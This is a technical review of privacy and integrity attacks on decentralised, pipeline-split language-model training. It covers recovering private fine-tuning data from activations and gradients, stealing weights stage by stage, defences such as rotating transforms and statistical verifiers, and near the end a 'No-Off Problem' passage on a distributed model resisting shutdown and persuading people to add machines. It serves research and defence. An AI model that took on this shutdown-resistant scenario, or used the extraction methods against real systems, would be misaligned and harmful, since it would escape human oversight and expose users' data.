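The tests used models that are small by the standards of 2026, with at most 8 billion parameters for text matching and 3.8 billion for the token classifier. Luo and colleagues saw the same clusters in the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B, and Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in that model, so there is some reason to expect the attacks to work on larger models. The experiments also took place in laboratories. Luo and colleagues set up their own copy of the Petals software, and Dong and colleagues state that they attacked no real system.

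The strongest results all assume that the attacker has the exact weights of the earlier layers. Petals meets that condition because its models have open weights, so the owner of a middle stage can download the earlier layers and run the matching attack locally.

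## Recovering training data and labels during training

The weights change at every training step, so an attacker's downloaded copy of the earlier layers slowly goes out of date. This doesn't happen when a stage's owner reconstructs a user's prompt to a finished model, whose weights are fixed. But the attacker sees more during training, because the same examples often pass through several times and the activation gradients carry information about the correct answers.

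Private data usually enters at fine-tuning, when an organisation continues training a public model on its own records. The attacker can get the same public model, which gives it most of what it needs to recover that data.

### A decoder trained on the public base model

*Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (Dai, Lu and Zhou, 2025) introduced the activation inversion attack. A data owner fine-tunes a model split across six stages, and the curious owner of the third stage tries to recover the private training data. This attacker knows its own layers and whatever passes through them, but has no sample of the private data. It receives h_2 = f_2(f_1(x)), the output of the first two stages on a private input x, and looks for a function φ such that φ(h_2) ≈ x.

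1. The attacker works out the model's architecture from the layers it holds and downloads the public base model.
2. It runs public text (Wikipedia articles in the experiments) through the layers before its stage and records the activations. This gives it pairs of known text and activations.
3. It trains a decoder on these pairs. The decoder has 12 transformer layers and an output head, but no embedding layer, because its input already consists of vectors.
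4. It feeds the decoder the activations from the private fine-tuning run and reads off the text.

The base model can stand in for the private one only if fine-tuning leaves the activations roughly unchanged. Dai and colleagues compared the activations of the same text before and after fine-tuning, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. It was close to 1 in the early layers and above 0.5 in the last ones, even though they had overfitted the models with five passes over the private data to make the change as large as possible. The attack is therefore weaker when the attacker runs a later stage of the pipeline, but even there the decoder produced partly readable text.

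The attack targeted GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), Bloom-7B1 and LLaMA3-8B. On ordinary web text and scientific papers, the reconstructions scored between 0.88 and 0.98 on ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. A harder test used 1,000 invented personal records. The table shows how often the attack recovered each detail exactly, ignoring spaces and punctuation.

| Detail | GPT2-XL | Bloom-7B1 | LLaMA3-8B |
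|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Job | 97% | 98% | 89% |
| Social security number | 76% | 57% | 38% |
| Home address | 56% | 57% | 41% |
| Email address | 55% | 62% | 42% |
| Phone number | 25% | 42% | 16% |
| Bitcoin address | 22% | 4% | 3% |

The paper's introduction credits the 62% email figure to GPT2-XL, but its results table gives 55% for that model and 62% for Bloom-7B1.

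Birthdays are short and follow a format common in the base model's training data, whereas a Bitcoin address is a long random string, and one wrong character counts as a failure. Dai and colleagues note that the decoder typically got more than 80% of the characters in such strings right. A nearly complete Bitcoin address may be enough to find the real one, because used addresses are listed on a public ledger, while a phone number with one wrong digit is of limited use.

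For comparison, Dai and colleagues also tried to extract emails and phone numbers by prompting the fine-tuned model. The better of two methods recovered 18% of the emails from Bloom-7B1, and neither recovered anything from LLaMA3-8B. So the operator of a stage can learn private details that are hard to extract by prompting the finished model.

The attack failed when the decoder had a different architecture from the victim. Dai and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens at each position, so lower is better. Against LLaMA3-8B, a Llama-style decoder had a perplexity of 12.57 on the personal records. Decoders built like Mistral and Qwen2.5, two other open models, had perplexities of about 2,000 and 1,800, although they had done well on the Wikipedia text.

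This is a weak protection, since the attacker can see from its own layers which architecture to copy. The attacker also doesn't always need to match the victim's architecture. In *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024) decoded activations from Llama-2 with a small one-layer recurrent network instead of a transformer. They trained it on news text and tested it on five collections of private text. It scored 65 out of 100 on programming questions and between 82 and 96 on the rest, using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

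The attacker's public text affects how well the decoder works. When Chen and colleagues replaced the names, dates and similar details in the news text with other realistic ones, the decoder scored 96 on the original articles. The score fell to 74 when they used blank tags such as "name" instead. The decoder seems to need training on realistic names, though not on the victim's.

### Split learning and forged gradients

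These attacks descend from work on split learning, which dates from about 2018 and lets organisations such as hospitals train a shared network without exchanging their records. In the basic version, the client runs the first layers, f, and the server runs the rest and computes the loss. If the labels are private too, the client also computes the loss, and in some versions it runs the last few layers. The server is then like a middle stage in a pipeline.

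*Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) showed that a malicious server can train the client's layers to leak the client's data, even without knowing those layers. Early proponents had considered the data safe partly because the server lacked this knowledge. The attack requires public data of the same kind as the client's, such as other photographs of faces if the client is training on faces.

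1. The server trains its own encoder e and decoder d on the public data, until d(e(x)) ≈ x.
2. It trains another network, a discriminator, to tell the encoder's output apart from the client's activations f(x).
3. It abandons the agreed task. Instead of the true gradient, it sends the client a gradient that makes f(x) look more like the encoder's output.
4. The client updates its layers as usual. After many rounds, f(x) is in a format that d can read, and the server decodes the private data.

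The client cannot directly detect a forged gradient, because it has the same form as a genuine one and comes from the only party able to compute it. Pasquini and colleagues report precise reconstructions of individual training examples.

A malicious second stage in a pipeline could do the same to the first, because it computes the g_1 that the first stage relies on. Whether this would work on a large language model is an open question. *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026), a framework for testing such systems, treats a server that alters gradients as a separate and stronger attacker, and its main results concern a passive one. There is also less reason to try the attack when the first layers come from a public model, because a passive attacker can already read most of the text. Forged gradients pull the model away from its real task, so the loss would probably stop improving, and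 averaging among replicas of the first stage would dilute the effect of the forged gradients. The attack makes most sense when the first layers are secret or start from random weights.

### How gradients reveal labels

In another form of split learning, one party holds the inputs and the other holds the labels. For example, an advertising company might know what customers clicked on, while an online shop knows which of them bought something. The label holder returns gradients to the input holder, which can use them to infer the labels.

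Suppose there are two possible labels, 0 and 1, and the label holder runs only a final layer with weights w. The model predicts a probability p that the label is 1. With the usual loss, the gradient for an activation h is

∂L/∂h = (p − y) w

where y is the true label. Because p lies between 0 and 1, the factor p − y is negative whenever y = 1 and positive whenever y = 0. The gradients for the two labels point in exactly opposite directions, so sorting them into two groups reveals who bought something, up to the question of which group is which. With more layers in between, the directions are less clean but may still form groups. *Similarity-based Label Inference Attack against Training and Inference of Split Learning* exploits such similarities: this 2022 paper infers labels by clustering either gradients or activations, during training and afterwards.

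Label leakage is more serious in language models than in the setting where researchers first studied it. A yes-or-no label says little about the input, whereas in next-token training the labels are the text itself. If W is the output head's matrix, p the predicted probabilities and y a vector with a 1 at the correct token, then the gradient for the activation entering the head is

g = Wᵀ(p − y)

The negated gradient, −g, is a weighted sum of the rows of W, with a positive weight on the correct token's row and negative weights on the others, so it tends to point towards the correct token. The gradients a stage receives at position *i* therefore leak some information about token *i* + 1.

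### Gradient matching with only part of the model

Gradient inversion is also well known from data-parallel training, where each participant shares weight gradients for the whole model. The attacker makes up an input and a label, computes the weight gradients they would produce, and adjusts the input and label until the computed gradients match the observed ones.

A pipeline stage can't do this directly because, as Dai and colleagues point out, it has neither the complete model nor the complete set of weight gradients. The weight gradients of its own layers give it no new information, because it calculates them from data it already has.

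Chen and colleagues found a way around this for split fine-tuning. The server knows the activations h that it sent to the client's last layers, so it doesn't have to guess an input. It runs h through a public copy of those layers, tries a label sequence y′, and adjusts y′ until the resulting gradient matches the one the client returned:

minimise over y′: distance(∂L(h, y′)/∂h, g)

An attacker who recovers the labels also has the text, with its tokens in the right order, because there is one activation and one gradient for each position. Gradient inversion in data-parallel training, by contrast, often recovers the right words in the wrong order.

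The full attack, BiSR, combines this step with two others. A decoder trained on public text makes a first guess, gradient matching corrects it, and a final optimisation brings it closer to the activations from the client's first layers. In tests on Llama-2-7B, the client held the first six and last five of the 32 layers, and the server held the other 21. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on programming questions, which differed most from the news text the decoder had trained on.

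| Model | Decoder alone | With gradients | With activation matching | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 65 | 83 | 87 | 93 |
| GPT-2 Large | 89 | 95 | 97 | 97 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 64 | 87 | 87 | 87 |

Training the decoder on the wrong kind of text weakens the attack, but using gradients makes up much of the difference. Gradients help less once the attacker has also matched the activations, and they don't help for two of these three models.

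### How much outdated weights hinder the attacker

Chen and colleagues call the small effect of fine-tuning on activations the "not-too-far" property. They tested it by training the client's layers on other data for up to 24,000 steps before the attack began, while the attacker kept using the original weights. BiSR's score did not fall, going from 93 with no extra training to 95 after 24,000 steps. The attack also scored 96 against Vicuna, a chatbot other developers made from Llama-2.

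A good first guess seems to make up for weights that are slightly wrong. This may explain why this result differs from the poor ones Dong and colleagues got with approximate weights when they attacked private models adapted from Llama-3. Their optimisation started without a guess, while BiSR starts from a decoder's guess. An older attack that relied mainly on optimisation scored only 49 to 63 in Chen and colleagues' test.

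The extra training also changed the model fairly little, because it used LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. If a model is instead trained from random weights, no public copy exists, so an attacker would need the current weights of the earlier stages. In an open network, the attacker might get them by running a replica in each of those stages, since replicas synchronise their weights.

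### What gradients add to activations

Gradients may add little to an attack if activations alone reveal most of the text. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) tested this by comparing two attackers that differed only in whether they could see the gradients. The 12-layer GPT-2 was split after its sixth layer, and both attackers used the public weights of the first six layers to try to recover 256 Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens each.

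At each position, the attacker without gradients lists the 32 tokens that best fit the activation. It then tests candidates token by token, much like the matching attacks on prompts, but keeps the two best partial texts at each step. The attacker with gradients replaces half of each list with tokens chosen using the gradient at the previous position.

| | Activations only | Activations and gradients |
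|---|---|---|
| Tokens recovered | 94.20% | 97.38% |
| Passages recovered exactly | 13.71% | 37.77% |

The small gain in token accuracy, from 94.20% to 97.38%, greatly increases the number of passages recovered exactly, because the average number of errors in a 32-token passage falls from almost two to fewer than one. The first token does not benefit, because no earlier position predicts it. Both attackers got it wrong in almost half the passages, although in about a third of those cases the only mistake was a leading space.

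The improvement comes from the information in the gradients. When Politis and Pappas gave the attacker the gradients from a different passage, it recovered 93.91% of tokens, slightly fewer than with no gradients.

An attack using gradients alone recovered 50% of tokens when the split came after layer 6, but only 24% when it came after layer 3. Gradients start at the output, so they carry more information about the text near the end of the model. Most attacks on activations show the reverse pattern, so a late position in the pipeline hinders an attacker less during training than during use.

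The same experiment also measured how much outdated weights hinder the attacker. With the client's trained weights instead of the public ones, the attacker that saw both signals recovered 98.27% of tokens and 58.55% of passages. The client had trained on only 128 short passages, so a longer run might widen the gap. GPT-2 is also very small by current standards. *LLM-Attack Suite* reports the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a second confirmation, but it adds a comparison with a version of BiSR adapted to a single split, which recovered 93.21% of tokens with the public weights and 98.25% with the trained ones.

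### Larger models, and a decoder that improves with training

*Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on four larger models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, as they were trained on banking requests, general service requests and mental-health conversations. Without a defence, BiSR's reconstructions scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on ROUGE-1 for every model and dataset.

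Jin and colleagues also tested an attack that needs no extra training or search. The server runs the activations it receives through the rest of the model and reads the predicted next tokens. The attack scored 0.65 to 0.71 on the mental-health conversations. It scored at most 0.13 on the short banking and service requests because they gave the model little text to predict from.

This simple attack scored higher as fine-tuning on the mental-health conversations proceeded. Fine-tuning trains the model to predict the private text, so it also improves the attacker's decoder. Jin and colleagues argue that this limits defences that add noise, since noise strong enough to break the decoder also spoils the training.

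They gave the server the client's current weights after every step. The server in their design already collects the clients' updated layers, but a middle pipeline stage would not normally have these weights. It would have to rely on public copies, as Chen and colleagues' attacker did, with somewhat older models.

Data can also leak after training. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) considers a server that keeps the fine-tuned middle layers and the original versions of the client's layers, and uses them to reconstruct the finished model's prompts and answers. An attacker can also use membership inference to test whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data, without recovering its text. According to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), these attacks are typically simpler than full reconstruction and harder to prevent with existing defences.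 One such attack attaches imitation client layers to the server's layers and uses the resulting model to test for membership.

### Decoys that gradients expose

Gradients can also undo a defence that works for activations. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) examined a system in which a trusted machine held the data and the loss, and an untrusted one trained middle layers of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3. Each message contained 32 real vectors and 48 decoys. The system had passed its privacy test, but that test covered only the activations sent to the untrusted machine.

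The loss did not depend on the decoy vectors, so their gradients were exactly zero. Anyone who received the gradients could discard the 48 zero rows and keep the 32 real ones. This worked on all 4,096 messages in each of nine training runs. The real vectors were still compressed, scrambled and noisy, and an attack on their content recovered only about one more token in a hundred than always guessing the most common token. Limiting the size of the gradients and adding noise to them removed the zeros with almost no reduction in the model's quality.

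In the same study, Politis and Pappas say they did not measure attacks that combine observations from many training steps. Their GPT-2 experiment used a single snapshot of a model after training. An attacker in a real run could record the same example on every pass through the data and compare the versions. This comparison could matter most when noise is used to protect the activations, because fresh noise partly averages out over several passes while the text stays the same.

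## Taking the model's weights, and keeping any one party from assembling them

A GPU must hold its stage's weights in memory to compute with them, so its owner can copy them unless special hardware hides them. Copying gains the owner nothing if the model's weights are already public. Ye and colleagues note that distributed inference mostly uses open models because running a proprietary one reveals its weights to the participants.

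Weight theft matters for a company's private model, and for a model that strangers train together hoping to earn money from it. Pluralis' *A Third Path* proposes paying contributors with part-ownership, which works only if no participant can obtain the complete weights. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) explains that a single data centre could run the finished model more cheaply than the network, so anyone with a full copy could undercut the people who paid for the training. The code and training data can stay public. Copied early layers also help an attacker read users' prompts.

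### Collecting the stages one at a time

If the owners of one machine in each stage pool their weights, they immediately have the whole model. A single attacker can collect the same weights more slowly by leaving and rejoining under new names until it has held every stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) calls this second method a piecewise Sybil attack, after the usual term for one party posing as many.

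They also calculate the odds. Suppose the attacker controls a fraction p of the available machines, each of S stages has R replicas, and the network assigns machines at random. Over T time steps, the probability that the attacker holds every stage at least once is

[1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S

An attacker who controls 10 of 1,000 machines has an 88% chance of holding every stage of a 20-stage pipeline, with five replicas per stage, at least once within 100 time steps. The formula assumes a fresh assignment at every step, so a real attack would take longer, but a long run gives the attacker many chances to rejoin.

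Pieces copied weeks apart during training may fit together poorly, so a finished model is the easier target.

### Rebuilding a missing stage

An attacker who has most of the stages might train replacements for the rest. The closest measurements come from research on accidental failures. In Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen's *All is Not Lost* (2025), a stage disappears during training, a new machine replaces it using a weighted average of the two neighbouring stages' weights, and training continues. This works because neighbouring layers in a language model perform partly similar functions.

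After 30,000 steps with a 16% chance of a stage failure per hour, a 1.5-billion-parameter model split into six stages reached a perplexity of 17.59 on web text, compared with 16.07 without failures. The reported times imply that a 500-million-parameter model needed about 14,500 steps to reach a target loss at a 5% failure rate, compared with 10,000 without failures. At that rate, at least about 18 stages would have failed during training, so each failure added at most roughly 2.5% to the length of a run without failures.

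This is only a rough guide to how much work theft would take, because the failures happened throughout training, and recovering a half-trained stage takes less retraining than recovering a finished one. The averaging method also fails when two consecutive stages are missing, and it needs extra preparation to replace the first or last stage.

It also matters which layers the attacker is missing. In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, Huang, Li and colleagues hid some of a model's layers in secure hardware, then attacked it by distillation, training a substitute to imitate the model's answers. Distillation could produce a working replica when only the top layer was hidden. Hiding the same number of early layers gave better protection. An attacker who lacks only the last stage can therefore probably copy the model more easily than one who lacks the first.

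Larger gaps may be much harder to fill. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) describes an attempt to relearn withheld feed-forward weights of Llama-3-8B by distillation. The resulting model had a perplexity of 256.62, compared with 12.72 for the original, but one failed attempt does not show how much a successful one would cost.

### Transforms that change over time

Long and colleagues propose a defence that lets participants copy their stages but makes copies taken at different times incompatible. It inserts a random invertible matrix T and its inverse at each stage boundary, then folds them into the weights on either side.

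A model of width 2 shows how this works. Let V be the last matrix of stage 1 and U the first matrix of stage 2, with semicolons separating the rows:

V = [1 2; 0 1], U = [1 0; 1 1]

For the input x = (1, 1), stage 1 sends xV = (1, 3), and stage 2 computes (1, 3)U = (4, 3). Now choose

T = [0 1; −1 0], T⁻¹ = [0 −1; 1 0]

Stage 1 replaces V with VT = [−2 1; −1 0], and stage 2 replaces U with T⁻¹U = [−1 −1; 1 0]. Because (VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU, the two stages together still compute the same function. Combining a copy of one stage from before the change with a copy of the other from after it gives a different function.

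| Copy of stage 1 | Copy of stage 2 | Activations sent | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Before | (1, 3) | (4, 3) |
| After | After | (−3, 1) | (4, 3) |
| Before | After | (1, 3) | (2, −1) |
| After | Before | (−3, 1) | (−2, 1) |

In a real model T has thousands of rows. One stage generates it and sends it to the next, both fold it in, and both are supposed to delete it. They repeat this at every time step on top of the earlier changes. To join a copy of stage 1 from time t to a copy of stage 2 from a later time t′, an attacker needs the product of all the transforms in between, called the bridge matrix:

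T̂ = T(t+1) … T(t′)

Newcomers have to wait two time steps before joining, because a dishonest participant may have kept the one transform it received, which is enough to bridge a single step.

Transformers need two adjustments. Each layer adds its input to its output, so the input must first pass through an extra matrix that depends on the transforms at both ends. Normalisation depends on each vector's length, which an arbitrary transform would change, so the stage also stores a matrix that restores the right length without revealing the original coordinates.

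Long and colleagues conclude that an attacker now needs every stage within three consecutive time steps. The probability of this is about

(T − 2) × [1 − (1 − p)^(3R)]^S

For the attacker with 10 machines out of 1,000, that chance is about one in 120 billion over a million steps, which would take nearly a year at 30 seconds per step. The protection depends heavily on the number of stages. If the same 100 places formed four stages with 25 replicas each, the attacker would have an 8% chance in any three consecutive steps. The defence also relies on most participants being honest and on no attacker controlling more than a small share of the machines.

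### Measured costs of the transforms

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 successive transforms to Qwen 2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2-1B. At 32-bit precision, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. At 16-bit precision, rounding errors eventually ruined the models unless each machine kept a more precise copy of its weights on disk and applied the transforms to that copy.

For the Llama model with a change every 30 seconds, they estimate 3% more latency, 0.1% more network traffic and 10% more GPU memory, based on simulations on a single machine. Traffic could be a bigger problem on home connections, because the size of a transform grows with the square of the model's width. At a width of 4,096 and four bytes per number, a transform is 67 MB and takes about 5 seconds to send over a 100-megabit connection, or a sixth of every 30-second interval.

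They also trained three sizes of GPT-2 on 1.9 billion tokens, changing the transforms every half a million tokens. With orthogonal transforms, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths, the final losses were within 0.01 of those from ordinary training, and training took 1.6% longer. Transforms that also noticeably stretched the vectors made training worse. For the largest model, the loss rose from 3.16 to 4.48 at a moderate setting.

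Changing the coordinates also restricts the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The widely used Adam optimiser keeps a running average of squared gradients. Squaring discards the signs, so the average cannot be converted to the new coordinates. Long and colleagues used Muon, which avoids this problem.

### Learning the map between mismatched copies

An attacker could still collect mismatched stages and try to work out how to join them. Long and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a Llama 3.2-1B model with mismatched transforms. The model's perplexity started above 60,000, about as bad as with random weights. Reducing it to 20 took at least 60% of the computing needed to train from scratch, and reducing it to 17 took about 80%.

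This falls short of the goal in Pluralis' *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* that extraction should cost more than training. It would still deter most attackers if no cheaper method existed. However, the experiment introduced a mismatch between every pair of adjacent layers, whereas a thief who copies whole stages has a mismatch only where two stages meet. The experiment also retrained the stitched model, but a thief could freeze the copied layers and learn only the bridge matrices. A four-stage model of width 4,096 would need three of these matrices, which together contain about 50 million numbers, compared with the model's 8 billion weights.

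*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used a similar map, a learned matrix and offset, to start a computation in one language model and finish it in another. Some performance was lost because no such map fits two different models perfectly. Mapping between two copies of a transformed model is easier, since a perfect map exists by construction.

An attacker may not need to train anything. If the same inputs pass through the network at both times, the activations satisfy

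X(t′) = X(t) T̂

With about as many varied tokens as the model's width, this is an ordinary system of linear equations. Long and colleagues accept that solving it would make extraction almost effortless. They consider identical inputs impractical because the network sends data to random pipelines, and they expect statistical checks to catch a stage that injects false activations.

They do not consider an attacker who is also a customer. Such an attacker could send the same few prompts while running stage 5 and later while running stage 6, repeating them each time until they passed through its own machines. Checks for false activations would not flag these prompts, because they would be genuine. For a finished model the equations are exact up to rounding, but during training they would be only approximate because the weights change.

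Copied weights could also let an attacker assemble the model. According to Long and colleagues' equations, two copies of the same stage from a finished model differ only by the bridge matrices, so comparing them reveals those matrices. An attacker who held stages 1 and 2 together, and later stages 2 and 3, could use the two copies of stage 2 to connect stage 3 to the first two. By repeating this along the pipeline, the attacker could assemble the whole model without ever holding more than two neighbouring stages at once. The odds of one in 120 billion do not account for this attack. Long and colleagues recommend keeping machines in their assigned stages, which would make such pairs harder to obtain, but they did not test the attack.

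Even different inputs might be enough. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) translates text embeddings between models without any paired examples. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu, 2026) aligns models' internal vectors by their overall geometry. With little or no pairing, its method matched results from paired data on tasks that included joining parts of separate models. Orthogonal transforms leave this geometry intact because they preserve every distance and angle between vectors. Neither method has been tried on these transforms, and the vectors at a single boundary in a large language model may be harder to align.

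Frequent changes can also give an attacker more versions to compare. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, attacked models that ran on users' devices with disguised weights. The disguises reordered and rescaled the columns of each matrix and added simple masks, with new random choices every few rounds. The attack combined several disguised versions with the public model that the private one was derived from, and produced substitutes that performed nearly as well as the originals.

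Dense random transforms hide more than those disguises do. But if a pipeline fine-tunes an open model, the attacker can estimate the transforms by comparing each copied stage with the public weights, since fine-tuning may have changed them only slightly. Pluralis lists research on adapting open-weight models across decentralised GPUs, so this case may arise in practice. If the model is trained from random weights, the attacker has no public weights to compare with.

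### A model that no single party can download

Long and colleagues warn that if the defence works, nobody could inspect the weights for safety evaluations or disable them, which could help people run harmful AI services without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model's behaviour together and publish the results. Such monitoring can test the model's answers, but it doesn't replace access to its internal workings.

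Long calls the difficulty of shutting down such a model the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the main risk of this kind of training. Unlike a model on one company's servers, which the company can switch off, a distributed model keeps running as long as enough machines remain to hold all its stages, and owners lose income if they withdraw their machines. A model able to influence people might also persuade others to add machines.

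Better checks on participants' work could make a dangerous training run harder to control. If checks are weak, outsiders could halt the run by joining it and sending false gradients. Long expects checks that are nearly perfect and add little overhead to remove that option, possibly leaving only physical measures such as cutting communications.

Long also sees a safety benefit in weights that nobody can extract, because changing the model would require the cooperation of many participants. With open weights, anyone can fine-tune away the safeguards in private. The benefit disappears if someone assembles copied stages into the full model. Long concludes that decentralised training would reduce the overall risk from advanced models, because its methods and data would be public and control would be shared. Long works at Pluralis, whose plans depend on models of this kind.

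Shared control also requires that no participant dominates the network. In Agora's May 2026 run, Pluralis may have supplied most of the computing power. If so, it very probably had machines in every stage at the same time, so it could have copied the whole model despite the transforms. Withdrawing its machines could also have stopped the run.

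## Corrupting training with false activations or gradients, and detecting it statistically

A machine owner who sends false activations or gradients can damage the weights of every stage, including those that never communicate with the owner's machine, whereas copying weights or reading activations leaves the training run intact. Snewin gives the example of a participant who sends random gradients because they take less computation to produce than correct ones.

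### How one false message spreads

Suppose a model has four stages, each with a single weight, that multiply their inputs by 2, 1, 3 and 1. The model's input is 1 and the correct answer is 5. The first three stages output 2, 2 and 6, and the last predicts 6. If the loss is half the squared error, the backward pass starts with a gradient equal to the error, 6 − 5 = 1. Each stage multiplies the gradient for its output by its stored input to get its weight gradient, and by its weight to get the gradient it sends to the previous stage.

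Suppose stage 2 flips the sign of its output and sends −2, but otherwise works correctly. Stage 3 outputs −6, stage 4 predicts −6, and the error becomes −11. The table compares this with a second attack, in which stage 2 works correctly but stage 3 sends back a gradient of −3 instead of 3.

| Stage | Correct weight gradient | After the false activation | After the false gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
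| 1 | 3 | −33 | −3 |
| 2 | 6 | −66 | −6 |
| 3 | 2 | 22 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 66 | 6 |

The false activation corrupts the weight gradients of all four stages, because later stages compute on it and the backward pass starts from the wrong prediction. The false gradient reaches only the stages before the attacker. Dolatabadi and colleagues give this difference as one reason why false activations can do more damage. The other is that activations are orders of magnitude larger than activation gradients, so an attacker can change them by more.

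If eight replicas average their weight gradients, an error in one replica's gradient shrinks to an eighth of its size, but all eight replicas then apply it.

The damage may first become visible in an honest machine's output. Suppose a check flags any output that differs from its expected value by more than 1%, and each machine doubles the deviation in its input. An attacker who changes their machine's output by 0.4% passes the check. The next machine's output is off by 0.8% and also passes. The output of the machine after that is off by 1.6%, so the check flags that machine even though it is honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues call this the cascading effect.

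### Flipped signs and random noise

Lu and colleagues were the first to demonstrate such an attack on a language-model pipeline. They fine-tuned models split across six machines, with trusted first and last stages and one malicious stage in between. In the forward attack, the malicious stage flips the sign of every number it sends on. In the backward attack, it replaces the activation gradients with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The attack rate is the probability that the malicious stage tampers. The table gives the perplexity of the fine-tuned models (lower is better).

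| Model and text | No attack | Forward, 0.3 | Forward, 0.7 | Backward, 0.3 | Backward, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, WikiText | 30 | 25 | 52 | 28 | 2,128 |
| OPT-350M, arXiv abstracts | 23 | 21 | 1,384 | 56 | 1,384 |
| OPT-350M, OpenWebText | 41 | 38 | 3,578 | 355 | 3,584 |
| GPT2-1.5B, WikiText | 40 | 56 | 2,504 | 25 | 788 |
| GPT2-1.5B, arXiv abstracts | 35 | 29 | 843 | 23 | 275 |
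| GPT2-1.5B, OpenWebText | 53 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

The attacks ruined nearly every run at the higher rate. The forward attack raised GPT2-1.5B's perplexity on WikiText from 40 to 2,504. The paper mentions increases of more than 200-fold in its text, but the largest increase in its results is 87-fold.

At the lower rate, the attacked model did better than the normal one in 7 of the 12 tests. Lu and colleagues suspect that the normal models had overfitted after many training iterations, and that the honest messages outweighed the occasional false ones. If so, the baseline was poor, and the comparison is weak evidence of how harmful occasional tampering is. Such tampering still isn't safe to ignore, because the same rate raised GPT2-1.5B's perplexity on OpenWebText from 53 to 989.

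These attacks are crude, and Lu and colleagues' setup made them easy because it had only one pipeline, so every batch passed through the malicious stage. As a remedy, they gave each machine a copy of the previous stage's layers.

### Comparing each message with a running average

Dolatabadi and colleagues designed their defence, SENTINEL, to avoid duplicated work. It uses the replicas that a larger network already has, and routes every message through a trusted verifier placed between each pair of consecutive stages. The verifier checks whether the message statistically resembles what the sending stage normally sends, without recomputing anything.

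They tested it against seven families of attack, each of which can target activations or activation gradients.

| Attack | What the malicious machine sends |
|---|---|
| Constant | The same number everywhere, such as all zeros |
| Random value | Numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 |
| Scaling | The correct vector times a fixed factor, such as −1 |
| Random sign | The correct vector with a random share of its signs flipped |
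| Bias addition | The correct vector plus random noise |
| Delay | What it sent some steps earlier, such as 100 |
| Invisible noise | Noise built from the correct vector's mean and spread |

Constant and random values suit a free-rider because they take almost no computation to produce. Scaling, sign flips and added noise make sense only for a saboteur, because the machine must first compute the correct result.

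For each stage, the verifier keeps an exponential moving average of the activations, which it updates at every step:

m_t = β m_(t−1) + (1 − β) · (mean of the replicas' activations at step t)

In most of the experiments, β was 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for a separate average of activation gradients. If one entry of the old activation average is 10 and the replicas' current mean is 12, the new entry is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 12 = 10.2. Individual messages vary with the text, but the average approaches the stage's typical pattern and tracks it as training changes the weights. The verifier leaves flagged messages out of the update.

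It measures the distance between each message and the average in four ways:

- the mean absolute difference between corresponding numbers;
- the average squared difference after rescaling both vectors to mean 0 and standard deviation 1;
- the share of positions where the signs differ;
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both vectors in random directions and measures how far one set of values would have to move to match the other.

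A message is suspicious if any one of these measures is abnormal. The measures miss different kinds of corruption. For instance, doubling every number in a message changes the absolute difference but not the message's signs or its rescaled version.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested the system with each measure alone against a mixture of attacks. The absolute difference gave a final loss of 3.88, close to the 3.83 with all four measures. The other three each gave a loss above 6. The rescaled distance had the second-best detection score of the four but the worst loss, 10.27. A high average detection rate therefore doesn't guarantee successful training, since one missed attack may be enough to ruin it.

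### Setting the threshold

Honest messages always differ somewhat from the average, and by an amount that changes during training. The verifier therefore sets its thresholds from recent experience. For each stage and measure, it collects the distances of accepted messages over the past 100 steps and finds their quartiles: q₁, the median q₂ and q₃. It flags a message at distance Γ if

|Γ − q₂| ≥ k (q₃ − q₁)

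Suppose the quartiles are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and k is 1.5. The allowed distance is then within 0.3 of the median, or between 0.7 and 1.3. A message can be suspicious for being too close to the average as well as too far from it. This is useful against a machine that just sends the average back, because real text should produce some variation.

The verifier also adjusts k, widening the limits if too many of the recently accepted messages would fall outside them and narrowing them if almost none would. The target false-alarm rate ranged from 0.01% to 5% across experiments. Dolatabadi and colleagues set this and several other parameters by trial runs for each configuration, so an operator would probably need to do some tuning too.

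### Upstream errors and bans

A verifier that flags a message warns the verifiers further along, so that they don't blame honest machines for an earlier attacker. For that batch, those later verifiers attribute any anomalies to the upstream machine and don't update their averages. In the backward pass, the verifiers replace the affected gradients with the running average of gradients. The machines keep working as usual, and the attacker gets no sign of having been detected. When the false message is a gradient, the verifiers replace the gradients for the stages before the attacker in the same way.

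The replacement gradient is only a typical one, unrelated to the actual text, so the model learns little from that batch. Dolatabadi and colleagues saw no effect on their training curves, which they attribute to the fact that the other replicas still sent useful signals.

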